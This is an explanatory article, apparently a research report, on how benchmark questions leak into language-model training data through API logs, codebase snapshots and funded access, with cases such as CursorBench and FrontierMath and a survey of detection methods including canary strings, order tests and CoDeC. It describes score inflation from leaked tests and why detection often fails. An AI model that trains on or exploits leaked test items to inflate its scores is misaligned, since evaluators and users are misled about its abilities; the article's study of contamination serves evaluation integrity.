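
The models were tested on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena. For every prompt, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with Llama 3.1 8B's and picked the better one.

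| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, and most of the improvement came from the first 30%. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the models hadn't become generally more capable. Singh and colleagues describe the gain as a lower bound because they trained only three versions and didn't tune the settings.

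Some of the gain may come from repeated questions. In Cohere's own log of Arena traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near copies. But that share looks too small to explain a rise of 26 points by itself. Much of the gain probably comes from learning what Arena users ask and which style of answer wins. In the longer formula, *h* may matter more than *g* here.

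A provider's model wouldn't benefit from a private benchmark in the same way. Each of the three models trained on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128), so a 30% share is about 50,000 examples. A log of a 200-item test would supply only 200 different questions, or about 0.1% of the total. The experiment shows that a large amount of traffic can help a model on a test drawn from that same traffic, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred unusual questions among millions of ordinary chats.

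Singh and colleagues also point out that a provider can benefit from traffic without training on it. The provider can use the traffic to decide how much of each kind of data to include in training, or to produce synthetic examples that resemble the traffic. Either could raise a benchmark score even if no test items enter the training data.

### Would frontier models gain as much?

None of these experiments involved a frontier model, and some of the numbers shouldn't be applied to one. The jump at around 100 copies comes from models with at most 344 million parameters that could solve almost no competition problems to begin with. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may shift at larger scales. Shi and Lipani's gains come from a model that had to learn each task from labeled examples, which current models rarely need.

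A model's size can both increase and reduce the effect of exposure. When Bordt and colleagues held the training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question raised the score by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. A much larger model might therefore learn more from a single copy, but larger models also train on far more text, so they have more opportunity to forget it. Bordt and colleagues report that Meta estimated contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one public benchmark and up to 14 on another. Meta based these estimates on overlaps with the training data rather than on a controlled experiment, and both benchmarks had been public for years.

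The arithmetic of partial leaks and the ceiling both apply to models of any size. Learning by vote may also carry over to some extent, since it helped models that had already been through extensive post-training. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, but only from 89.6% to 90.9% on MATH-500, where it had little room to improve.

The vote works best on questions that a model already gets right fairly often. Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, and it gained 45.4 points on the easiest and 16.8 on the hardest. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify errors when the answers are widely split, and proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. But strong agreement isn't always enough. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement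 Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from taking too few samples, which a provider can reduce, from errors the model makes consistently. Consistent errors generally can't be identified without outside information, such as an answer key.

This offers some protection to benchmarks like *Humanity's Last Exam*, which kept questions that current models failed. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a leaked question, voting will only make it give that answer more consistently. The protection weakens as models improve, because a later model may get the same question right in half its attempts. It disappears if the log includes the answer key, as it does when researchers use one of the provider's models as a judge.

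## Does keeping a test set private keep it clean?

A provider can't train on test questions it doesn't have, so many evaluators no longer publish theirs. In their description of a 2026 event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the organizers argue that models routinely absorb public test sets in pre-training, and that laboratories also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. They favor benchmarks whose owners never release them, run them under controlled conditions and keep refreshing them. They write that such benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design".

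Economic theory also gives some support to secrecy. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which a benchmark's owner sets the rules and a developer then decides where to put its effort. A developer that knows exactly what will count can work on that and neglect everything else. If the owner announces only that it will pick one of two scoring schemes at random, a developer that dislikes risk has to prepare for both. Whether secrecy is better overall depends on each economic model's assumptions, such as whether the developer's extra effort produces real improvement or only a better score.

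A closed model runs only on computers that its provider controls or has approved, so evaluators normally have to send it the test questions. The American standards institute NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps private. Evaluators can do much the same with an open-weight model, which they can download, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over the weights of their best models.

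If a benchmark's authors wrote the questions without a chatbot's help, sending them to a model that has finished training can contaminate only the provider's later models. "Impossible by design" fairly describes contamination of a private benchmark on the day of its first use, but most owners want to keep using the benchmark. Even the first test is unsafe if the questions come from material the provider already has.

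### CursorBench and Grok 4.5

Cursor built its private benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the company has a tool that traces finished code back to the request an engineer made to an AI agent. The request can then serve as a task, and the finished code as an example of a good solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the tasks as ambiguous and spread over multiple files.

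This looks like a good defense against contamination, since a web crawler can't read a company's internal code. Cursor also replaces tasks regularly, and TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* describes this as a way to reduce the risk further.

On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring Cursor, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). The two companies had trained it jointly, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how people and agents work on code. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear" and left the scores out of the announcement. It also removed the snapshot from the data for future models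 and started work on a larger update to the benchmark.

How much a snapshot helps a model depends on its date. Suppose an engineer asked an agent to fix a bug in February and saved the fix the next day. A snapshot from March would contain the fix, which is nearly the same as containing the answer. A snapshot from January would contain only the faulty code, but training on it would still make the model familiar with the files. Cursor didn't give the date, so outsiders can't tell how many tasks came before or after it. Even Cursor would find the advantage hard to measure, because the cleanest method is to train Grok 4.5 again without the snapshot.

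The case proves that non-public data can contaminate a private test. A web search would not have revealed the problem, and the benchmark's owner had good reason to keep the test clean. But the case doesn't prove that the contamination came through API logs. Cursor's engineers use the product to write its own code, so that code could have entered the training data through logs of ordinary use. Someone could also have copied the company's repository (its store of code and past versions) directly into the training data. The word "snapshot" fits the second explanation better, though Cursor doesn't say which is correct.

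Coding tools can send a whole repository to a provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes a researcher known as Cerblab, who tested the Grok Build command-line tool on a normal consumer login. Cerblab found that it uploaded every tracked file, including those the agent had never opened, along with the project's history. If a benchmark author had started the tool in a folder that held a private test, it would have exposed every tracked item, and perhaps earlier drafts that the author had since deleted. Cerblab's findings don't show that anyone trained on the files.

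Cursor could spot its mistake because it had access to both the benchmark and the training data. A university group would have only the benchmark and a provider only the training data, so neither would be likely to notice the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether the advantage ended with Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that the new model "builds on" Grok 4.5 and that Grok 4.5 generated many of its training examples. If Grok 4.6 started from weights trained on the snapshot, it could have inherited some of the advantage, but the announcement doesn't address this. Cursor and SpaceXAI then trained Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base model, so it is less likely to have inherited the advantage.

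CursorBench 4.0 introduced new and longer problems. On Cursor's leaderboard for this version, Grok 4.6 scores up to 41.4% and Grok 4.7 up to 46.3%. Grok 4.5 isn't listed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads with 57.8%, so any remaining advantage hasn't been enough to put a Grok model first.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch AI kept the problems off the web, but one of the companies whose models it tests had a copy by contract.

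On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI wasn't allowed to disclose this until that day. A new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, according to a timeline by the forum user bruce, but the terms of access didn't come out for another month. An Epoch AI contractor had complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role.

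Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI therefore had the solutions to most of a test that its competitors couldn't study.

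Part of the scandal was about what Epoch AI had not disclosed, more than about data. It needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI had access to nearly all of the problems, but its staff denied having trained on them or used them to guide o3's development, and there is no evidence that they did.

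A promise not to train on the problems wouldn't be enough, because a company can benefit from an answer key without training on it. For example, it could test ten versions of a model on the problems and release the one with the best score. None of the ten would have learned from the problems, but the choice would favor a version that happened to do well on them. OpenAI's staff denied any use in development, which would include this kind of selection.

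The held-out set was meant to let Epoch AI check results for itself. Besiroglu described the set as unseen by OpenAI, but under the published terms only the solutions are withheld from OpenAI. The set didn't exist yet when o3 scored 25%, so Epoch AI couldn't have used it to check that score at the time.

Fifty problems are enough to detect only large differences. If a model's true ability is 25% on both parts of the benchmark, chance alone will often make its scores on the 250 and the 50 differ by several points, and occasionally by 13 or more. Comparing the two scores would clearly expose a model that had memorized most of the solutions, but not one that had gained five points from exposure. The 50 problem statements could also help somewhat in training without their solutions, though less so for problems this hard.

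Afterward, Epoch AI mainly changed its disclosure practices. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to announce both publicly. These promises applied to further, even harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. Better disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a score, but OpenAI still has the questions.

### How evaluators grade secrecy

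The ARC Prize Foundation is more explicit than most about who can see its tests. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI benchmarks requires the test taker to work out an unstated rule. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation sends to commercial APIs, and another 120 that it keeps fully private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the semi-private tasks "carry some risk of leakage" and describes the private ones as "theoretically free from leakage".

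The private tasks are for a competition in which entrants submit a program instead of giving access to a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such program, which uses an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, compressed to fit on four graphics cards. The program has twelve hours to solve the puzzles and no internet connection, so the questions can't reach a provider's logs.

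Working offline prevents new exposure, but it can't undo contamination already in a downloaded model. If Alibaba had trained Qwen on leaked semi-private tasks, the program would contain what the model learned from them. The fully private tasks also avoid this problem, provided that nobody has ever sent them to an API.

ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement with every provider it tests on the semi-private tasks. It keeps web search off, because a model could leak a task by searching for it, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

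Scale AI supplies training data and also ranks models. According to Truong and colleagues, it blocks models from its private SEAL leaderboards if they may have seen the prompts through an API. Under a strict reading of this rule, only each company's first model could take a given test, so Scale would have to keep writing new tests to keep its rankings current.

| Test set | Can it test a closed model? | Who might have the questions afterward? | Can the same company's next model take it? |
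|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, public | Yes | Anyone | Yes |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | Yes | The tested providers, if zero data retention fails | Yes |
| ARC-AGI, fully private | No | A few trusted parties | Yes, if the model is open |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Yes | The tested providers, depending on the terms | No, if it may have seen the prompts |

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more opportunity to train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The comparison works best when scores are low. The public tasks on ARC-AGI-1 are easier, which can produce a clear gap, but the best models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves room for a gap of only 1.5 points whether or not anything leaked. On ARC-AGI-2, the two sets are so similar in difficulty that the gap was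 always small.

An evaluator that refuses to share its test questions may be unable to test the best model available. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic began storing prompts to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model and promised to post results if it could get them without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their proprietary prompts, but Vals AI, which runs both public and proprietary benchmarks, published scores for Fable 5 on its overall index.

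ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation evidently found acceptable terms later, though the page doesn't specify them.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked questions were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, private benchmarks should last longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. To measure this, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

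R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied and close to 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately enlarge the standard error by treating a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

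The five highest ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC Prize's results page, for example, range from 93.8% to 95.8%, a gap of 2 points. The formula treats the 120 semi-private tasks as about 11, which gives a standard error of about 9.5 points. R is then 0.21 and the index is 0.96, well into the range that Akhtar and colleagues label "very high". They had listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, so their account is already out of date.

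Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones did not differ meaningfully in saturation, and being private had no reliable effect in a statistical model that also included age, size and several other properties. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets alone are not a long-term defense.

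That advice is sensible, but four benchmarks are far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated. If private benchmarks had the same chance of saturation as the rest, all four would escape it by chance about one time in 16. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, at least on a simple count. The sample also included only benchmarks with up-to-date scores for multiple models, so the four were private benchmarks that somebody had already run on those models.

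If private benchmarks do saturate as quickly as public ones, though, leakage could be the reason. Every test of a closed model sends the questions to its provider, so after a few years providers have received a private set many times. Another possible reason is that models are getting better at mathematics or programming in general, in which case they will reach the top of every test in those subjects, regardless of who has seen the questions. Akhtar and colleagues lean toward an explanation between these two, in which developers learn what a well-known test is like and optimize for it, even if they never see its questions.

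The ARC competition's private tasks don't pass through APIs, so its results can help separate leakage from other causes of higher scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%, and all the winning programs can run offline. Leaked questions can't plausibly explain a 67-point rise on tasks that no provider has received.

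If programs on modest hardware can solve 91% of the unexposed puzzles, closed models could score around 95% on the semi-private ones without a leak. Some leakage may still have occurred, but progress is the better explanation for this benchmark. That progress may not be general, because ARC Prize publishes hundreds of practice puzzles, and a team can train a model on those, or on imitations of them, without making it much better at anything else.

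### One researcher's own questions

A test in a format that nobody trains for could help answer that question, and some researchers keep such tests private. In July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games on which the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning. But the gains were narrower on Witness, a private test kept by the researcher Guanghan Ning. That would be expected if part of the improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3's format, which ARC Prize had made public. It isn't strong evidence, since two tests can differ in difficulty and in what they measure.

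A company has little reason to target a personal test, because a high score on a test that few people have heard of brings no publicity. But the questions could still enter its training data by accident, since researchers like to run them on every new model and new models now appear very often. ARC Prize's results page lists seven Anthropic models from 9 June to 9 November 2026. Anyone who tested all seven sent Anthropic the same questions seven times in five months, possibly through accounts with different settings.

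Such tests are also weak because they are small. On 40 questions, the score of a model with a true ability of 60% has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so a jump from 55% to 65% between releases may be due to chance. The researcher can read every answer, which helps to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky guess or a memorized response, but readers who see only the score have to trust the researcher's judgment.

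### What secrecy costs in trust

Keeping a benchmark private is meant to protect it from contamination, but outsiders then can't check it by running it again, as they can with a public one. Truong and colleagues point out in their discussion of Scale AI that outsiders can't reproduce a private benchmark's results, study the individual questions that a model got wrong, or confirm that no model had seen the test.

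Errors in a private benchmark are also harder to find. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, which found that many frequently failed tasks rejected working code. OpenAI could discover this because it had the tasks. If a private benchmark had the same fault, a developer would see only a disappointing score, which the benchmark's owner might attribute to a weak model.

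Conflicts of interest also matter more when outsiders can't inspect the test set. Scale AI produces training data for companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that this data could resemble Scale's tests, which would help its customers even if it never shared a test question. They also worry that evaluators selling access or advice could bias a benchmark in their clients' favor without anyone noticing.

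Their solution is to keep the questions private and publish what the benchmark is supposed to measure, how its owner scores it, and the evidence that the scores are meaningful. The SAT works roughly this way. The College Board guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

ARC Prize follows much of this advice. It publishes its testing software and names its donors, which include AI laboratories. It gives donors no access to the private tasks. A panel of three academics reviews its policy, though not every result.

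Publishing the design tells developers what to practice for, and it wouldn't have solved the problem with FrontierMath. Epoch AI could have described the mathematics and the scoring perfectly and still left out the most important fact, that OpenAI had the answers. Some critics of secrecy, whose position Truong and colleagues summarize, object to hidden tests for this reason: they favor whoever has privileged access. These critics would publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. That would put competitors on an equal footing, but developers could train on every question from the day it appeared.

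## Can anyone outside the provider detect it?

No outside test found the contamination of CursorBench. Cursor could compare the benchmark with the training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can make the same comparison. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) checked 83 programming benchmarks against the training data for StarCoder, a family of open code models. Software compared about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts and flagged 6,643 as possible duplicates, which experienced programmers then reviewed. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's items had leaked, but the figure was 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified and 100% for QuixBugs, a set of short faulty programs.

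These figures are solid, but they only describe StarCoder. A new question's absence from StarCoder's training data, or from any other open corpus, is no evidence about whether it is in OpenAI's or Google's logs. A web search has the same limitation. With a closed model, outsiders have to look for traces of the test in the model's behavior.

| Method | What the outsider measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
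| Recitation | Whether the model can complete or reproduce an item | Text answers |
| Membership inference | How confidently the model predicts an item | Token probabilities |
| Order tests | Whether the model prefers the original order of questions or answer options | Token probabilities |
| CoDeC | Whether seeing other items makes the model less confident | Token probabilities |
| Canary strings | Whether the model knows a planted string | Text answers, or token probabilities for a finer test |
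| Watermarks | Whether the model's writing favors planted word choices | Text answers |
| Fresh twin | The gap between scores on old and new items | Text answers |

Token probabilities are the chances a model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word. Most methods that use them need the probabilities of the test question itself, so the API has to score text the user supplies, not just return a finished answer.

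### Asking the model to recite the test

About six months after ChatGPT's release, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked it for the first examples in several well-known datasets (*Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*). One was CoNLL-03, a set of news sentences with labels for people, places and organizations. ChatGPT reproduced the first training example with every label correct. It could also generate the test portion, including some of the annotators' mistakes, such as labeling China as a person. These mistakes are good evidence that it had seen the data, because a model that only understood the task would be unlikely to make them.

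Tests that rely on a benchmark's name don't work for an unpublished benchmark, because the model has probably never encountered the name. An outsider can instead supply the beginning of a question and see whether the model finishes it, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. But short questions leave little to finish. The first 60% of the farmer question ends at "and pays 15", and a model could guess most of the remaining ten words, "dollars for the stall. How much money does she keep?", without having seen the question.

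In February 2026, OpenAI used more persistent questioning on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, each with a programmer's fix. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the marking tests required a parameter that the task description never explicitly asked for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly linked the parameter to Django 4.1.

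OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then examined GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview:

1. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, its description, the correct fix and the tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned the model under examination over 15 turns, changing its approach in response to the answers.
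3. After each turn, a judge model graded how much specific information about the task had come out.
4. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

For some tasks, each model could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing, because the prompt had already mentioned that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the obvious fix is to check for that. However, the model also correctly stated that the real fix checks the password.

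These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show where the models saw it. Every fix is in the public history of its project, so a model could have learned it without training on the benchmark. Even Gemini's answer to an ID alone is ambiguous, because the ID contains the project's name and the number of the original code change.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and recommended it partly for that reason. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination.

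Such an audit would seriously compromise the secrecy of a private benchmark. The owner would have to give GPT-5 every question and its answer, so OpenAI would receive the whole test, and the provider of the model being audited would receive repeated hints about each item.

### Guessing from the model's confidence

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, assuming that it predicts training text unusually well. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult. The farmer question resembles thousands of other arithmetic problems, so a model may predict it easily without having been trained on it.

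The strongest methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a text rely on comparing several copies of the model, some trained with the text and some without. Researchers can train these copies in a laboratory, but someone auditing a single deployed model can't, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can put a reliable limit on how often membership inference wrongly identifies a text as training data when it is used on ordinary text and a production model. Auditors often estimate this error rate on texts written after the training cutoff, which the model can't have seen. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so they may be harder for the model to predict than older texts, even if it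 trained on neither.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed every extract of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", another name on the list, because its training data would still include reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books. A public benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale, since people discuss its questions in papers and forum posts.

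Later training can make detection even harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models. The methods became less reliable after reinforcement learning, and most were close to guessing when the contamination came at the end of training. Providers tend to use chats late in training, so logs may be among the hardest sources to detect.

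### Testing the order of questions and options

A published benchmark usually has a standard order, the one in the file that people download. If that order was arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to favor it than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a test with a known rate of false alarms. An outsider measures the probability that the model gives to the whole file, then shuffles the questions and measures again. With 99 random shuffles, a model that has never seen the file has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the original order a higher probability than all the shuffled ones.

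To measure how sensitive their contamination test is, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions. They used a faster version of the test that divides each file into 50 pieces. It missed all three test sets that appeared once in the training data. It began to detect sets reliably at around four copies, and at ten copies the chance of a false alarm was below 1 in 50 billion. When they checked four open models for eight public benchmarks, they found little evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination.

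This test is poorly suited to logs because an evaluation program sends each question in a separate request. Once a provider mixes those requests with millions of others, the order of the questions in the benchmark file is probably lost. The test might still detect contamination if a coding agent opened the whole file and the provider trained on that session several times.

A multiple-choice question keeps the order of its answer options even when it is separated from the rest of the benchmark. Four options can appear in 24 orders. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, flag a question if the model finds the original order more probable than the other 23. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on 500 questions from MMLU and then tried to distinguish these from 500 others. After one pass through the questions, the method was right 71% of the time, compared with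 50% for random guessing. For Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, it was right 60.3% of the time.

Judging by the published precision and recall, the method wrongly flagged about 20% of the questions left out of LLaMA-2's extra training, compared with about 6% for Qwen2. Chance alone would flag 1 in 24, or about 4%. LLaMA-2 may already have seen parts of MMLU. Question writers also often list options in a natural order, such as from smallest number to largest, which any model might prefer. Although the method raised few false alarms with Qwen2, it found only 26% of the questions that the model had trained on.

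If the answer options might have been in a different order in the training data, an outsider doesn't know which order to look for and has to check whether any order stands out. This check did no better than chance after the model had made one pass through the data.

A benchmark's creators can reduce the false alarms by randomly ordering the options for each question, recording that order, and using it in every run. Each question then has a 1-in-24 chance of being flagged for a model that has never seen the test. A 200-question test would produce about eight flags by chance, and would produce 20 or more in fewer than one in a thousand tries. This helps only with multiple-choice questions, and only when the API supplies the probabilities.

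### CoDeC

Rewording a question defeats an order test. CoDeC, short for "contamination detection via context", is less easily fooled. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Measure how confidently the model predicts a question by itself.
2. Put another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
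3. Repeat this for every question, and calculate the percentage for which the extra question lowered the model's confidence.

An extra question usually helps a model with an unfamiliar benchmark, because it indicates what kind of text will follow. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the extra question adds little and can disrupt its recall.

The method distinguished training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three simpler methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50%. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%.

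Zhang and colleagues' objection applies to the 99.9% figure, because the two groups contained different kinds of text. The training datasets included parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites. Zawalski and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, in which they trained four models further on individual datasets. The score for the chosen dataset rose above 90% each time, but this was much heavier exposure than 40 questions among millions of chats.

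CoDeC also gave high scores when a model had trained on altered versions of MMLU's questions, so it could help detect reworded items. But training on some MMLU questions also raised the score for unseen ones. If 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions leaked, CoDeC might show that the model was familiar with the benchmark's style, but it might not identify which 40. A model could get the same high score by training on similar questions that its provider had commissioned from experts. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data.

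### Canary strings and watermarks

A benchmark's files can also include a canary string, a unique, random-looking sequence of characters that is easy to recognize later. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced one in 2022 so that developers could remove any document containing it from their training data.

Developers haven't always filtered out documents that contain canary strings. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench canary. A model that reproduces the string has trained on a document containing it, but that document may not have been BIG-bench, because other benchmarks and blog posts have included the same string. According to the post, Google chooses not to filter by canary string and instead looks for the benchmark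 questions themselves.

Canary strings are often in the header of a file, which works well if a crawler copies the whole file but doesn't help with API logs. An evaluation program builds each prompt from one question and leaves out the header, so the provider can receive every question in the file without the canary. A filter that searches for the canary will let all of these prompts through, and a later model may have trained on every question without being able to reproduce the canary.

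*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between people, attaches its canary string to every private item. Even a request containing a single item should therefore include the canary, provided the evaluation program leaves it in the prompt. The paper treats it as a sign of a leak if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the private items. This is too confident, because the project also publishes the string in its public repository, where the model could have learned it.

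A provider can filter out text containing a canary only if it knows the string, but a canary is most useful to outsiders for detection if nobody has published it. A benchmark author could therefore include one published canary and one secret one. If the secret string is chosen at random from 1,000 candidates, the author can later check the probability the model assigns to each candidate. Zhang and colleagues show that if the author counts a top-ten rank for the true string as detection, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

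If a model doesn't reproduce a canary, that is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on it. The model may not have memorized the canary, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that this risk of memorization varies greatly with how the canary embeds its secret. The model may also have memorized the canary but not produce it on a given request. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), some models failed to produce a canary when they always chose the most probable next token, but the researchers recovered most or all of the canaries when they let the models choose with some randomness and tried several times.

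A watermark spreads a signal through the text's wording. The author uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then chooses green words slightly more often. A model trained on the text may pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect this preference when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

A private benchmark would fall far short of 5% of the training data. A 200-item test would have been only about 0.1% of the data in Cohere's fine-tuning experiment. Short questions also offer few choices of wording in which to embed a watermark, and a contractor who rewrites a question can remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

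### Writing a twin

If an API returns only text, an outsider can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the new and original questions. This directly measures score inflation, which is what most benchmark users care about. The comparison of GPT-4's results on old and recent Codeforces problems, mentioned earlier, is a rough version of this method. Sainz and colleagues trace that comparison to a post by Horace He, who saw the result as strong evidence of contamination.

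A smaller gap could easily be due to chance. If a model scores about 60% on 200 old questions and on 200 new ones, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the comparison could not reliably detect a true inflation of 3 points.

Matching the difficulty of the two benchmarks is an even bigger problem. Authors who write a twin a year later may have become better at writing hard questions, or may have used up their best ideas. Either could create a gap between the two scores or hide one. Comparing the scores can also miss contamination that improves a model's performance on the whole type of question, because both scores rise together.

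Even if a perfectly matched twin showed that a model had seen the questions, it wouldn't show how they reached the provider. Suppose a model trained in the autumn of 2026 was clearly trained on the 40 questions from the earlier timeline. The questions could have come from the February chat, the benchmark published in May, or the API tests in June.

### An experiment to isolate the route

Both problems have the same solution. The authors write all the questions first and let chance decide which ones a provider will receive:

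1. A group writes the questions without a chatbot's help and publishes none of them.
2. A computer assigns half of them at random to be sent. The group can publish a cryptographic hash of each half, as *AgentFairBench* does for its private items. A hash is a short code computed from the text, which lets others check later that nobody has moved a question from one half to the other.
3. The group sends the first half through one channel only, such as a personal ChatGPT account that allows training. The other half never leaves its own computers.
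4. It waits for a model whose training could have included those chats, and then tests that model on both halves.

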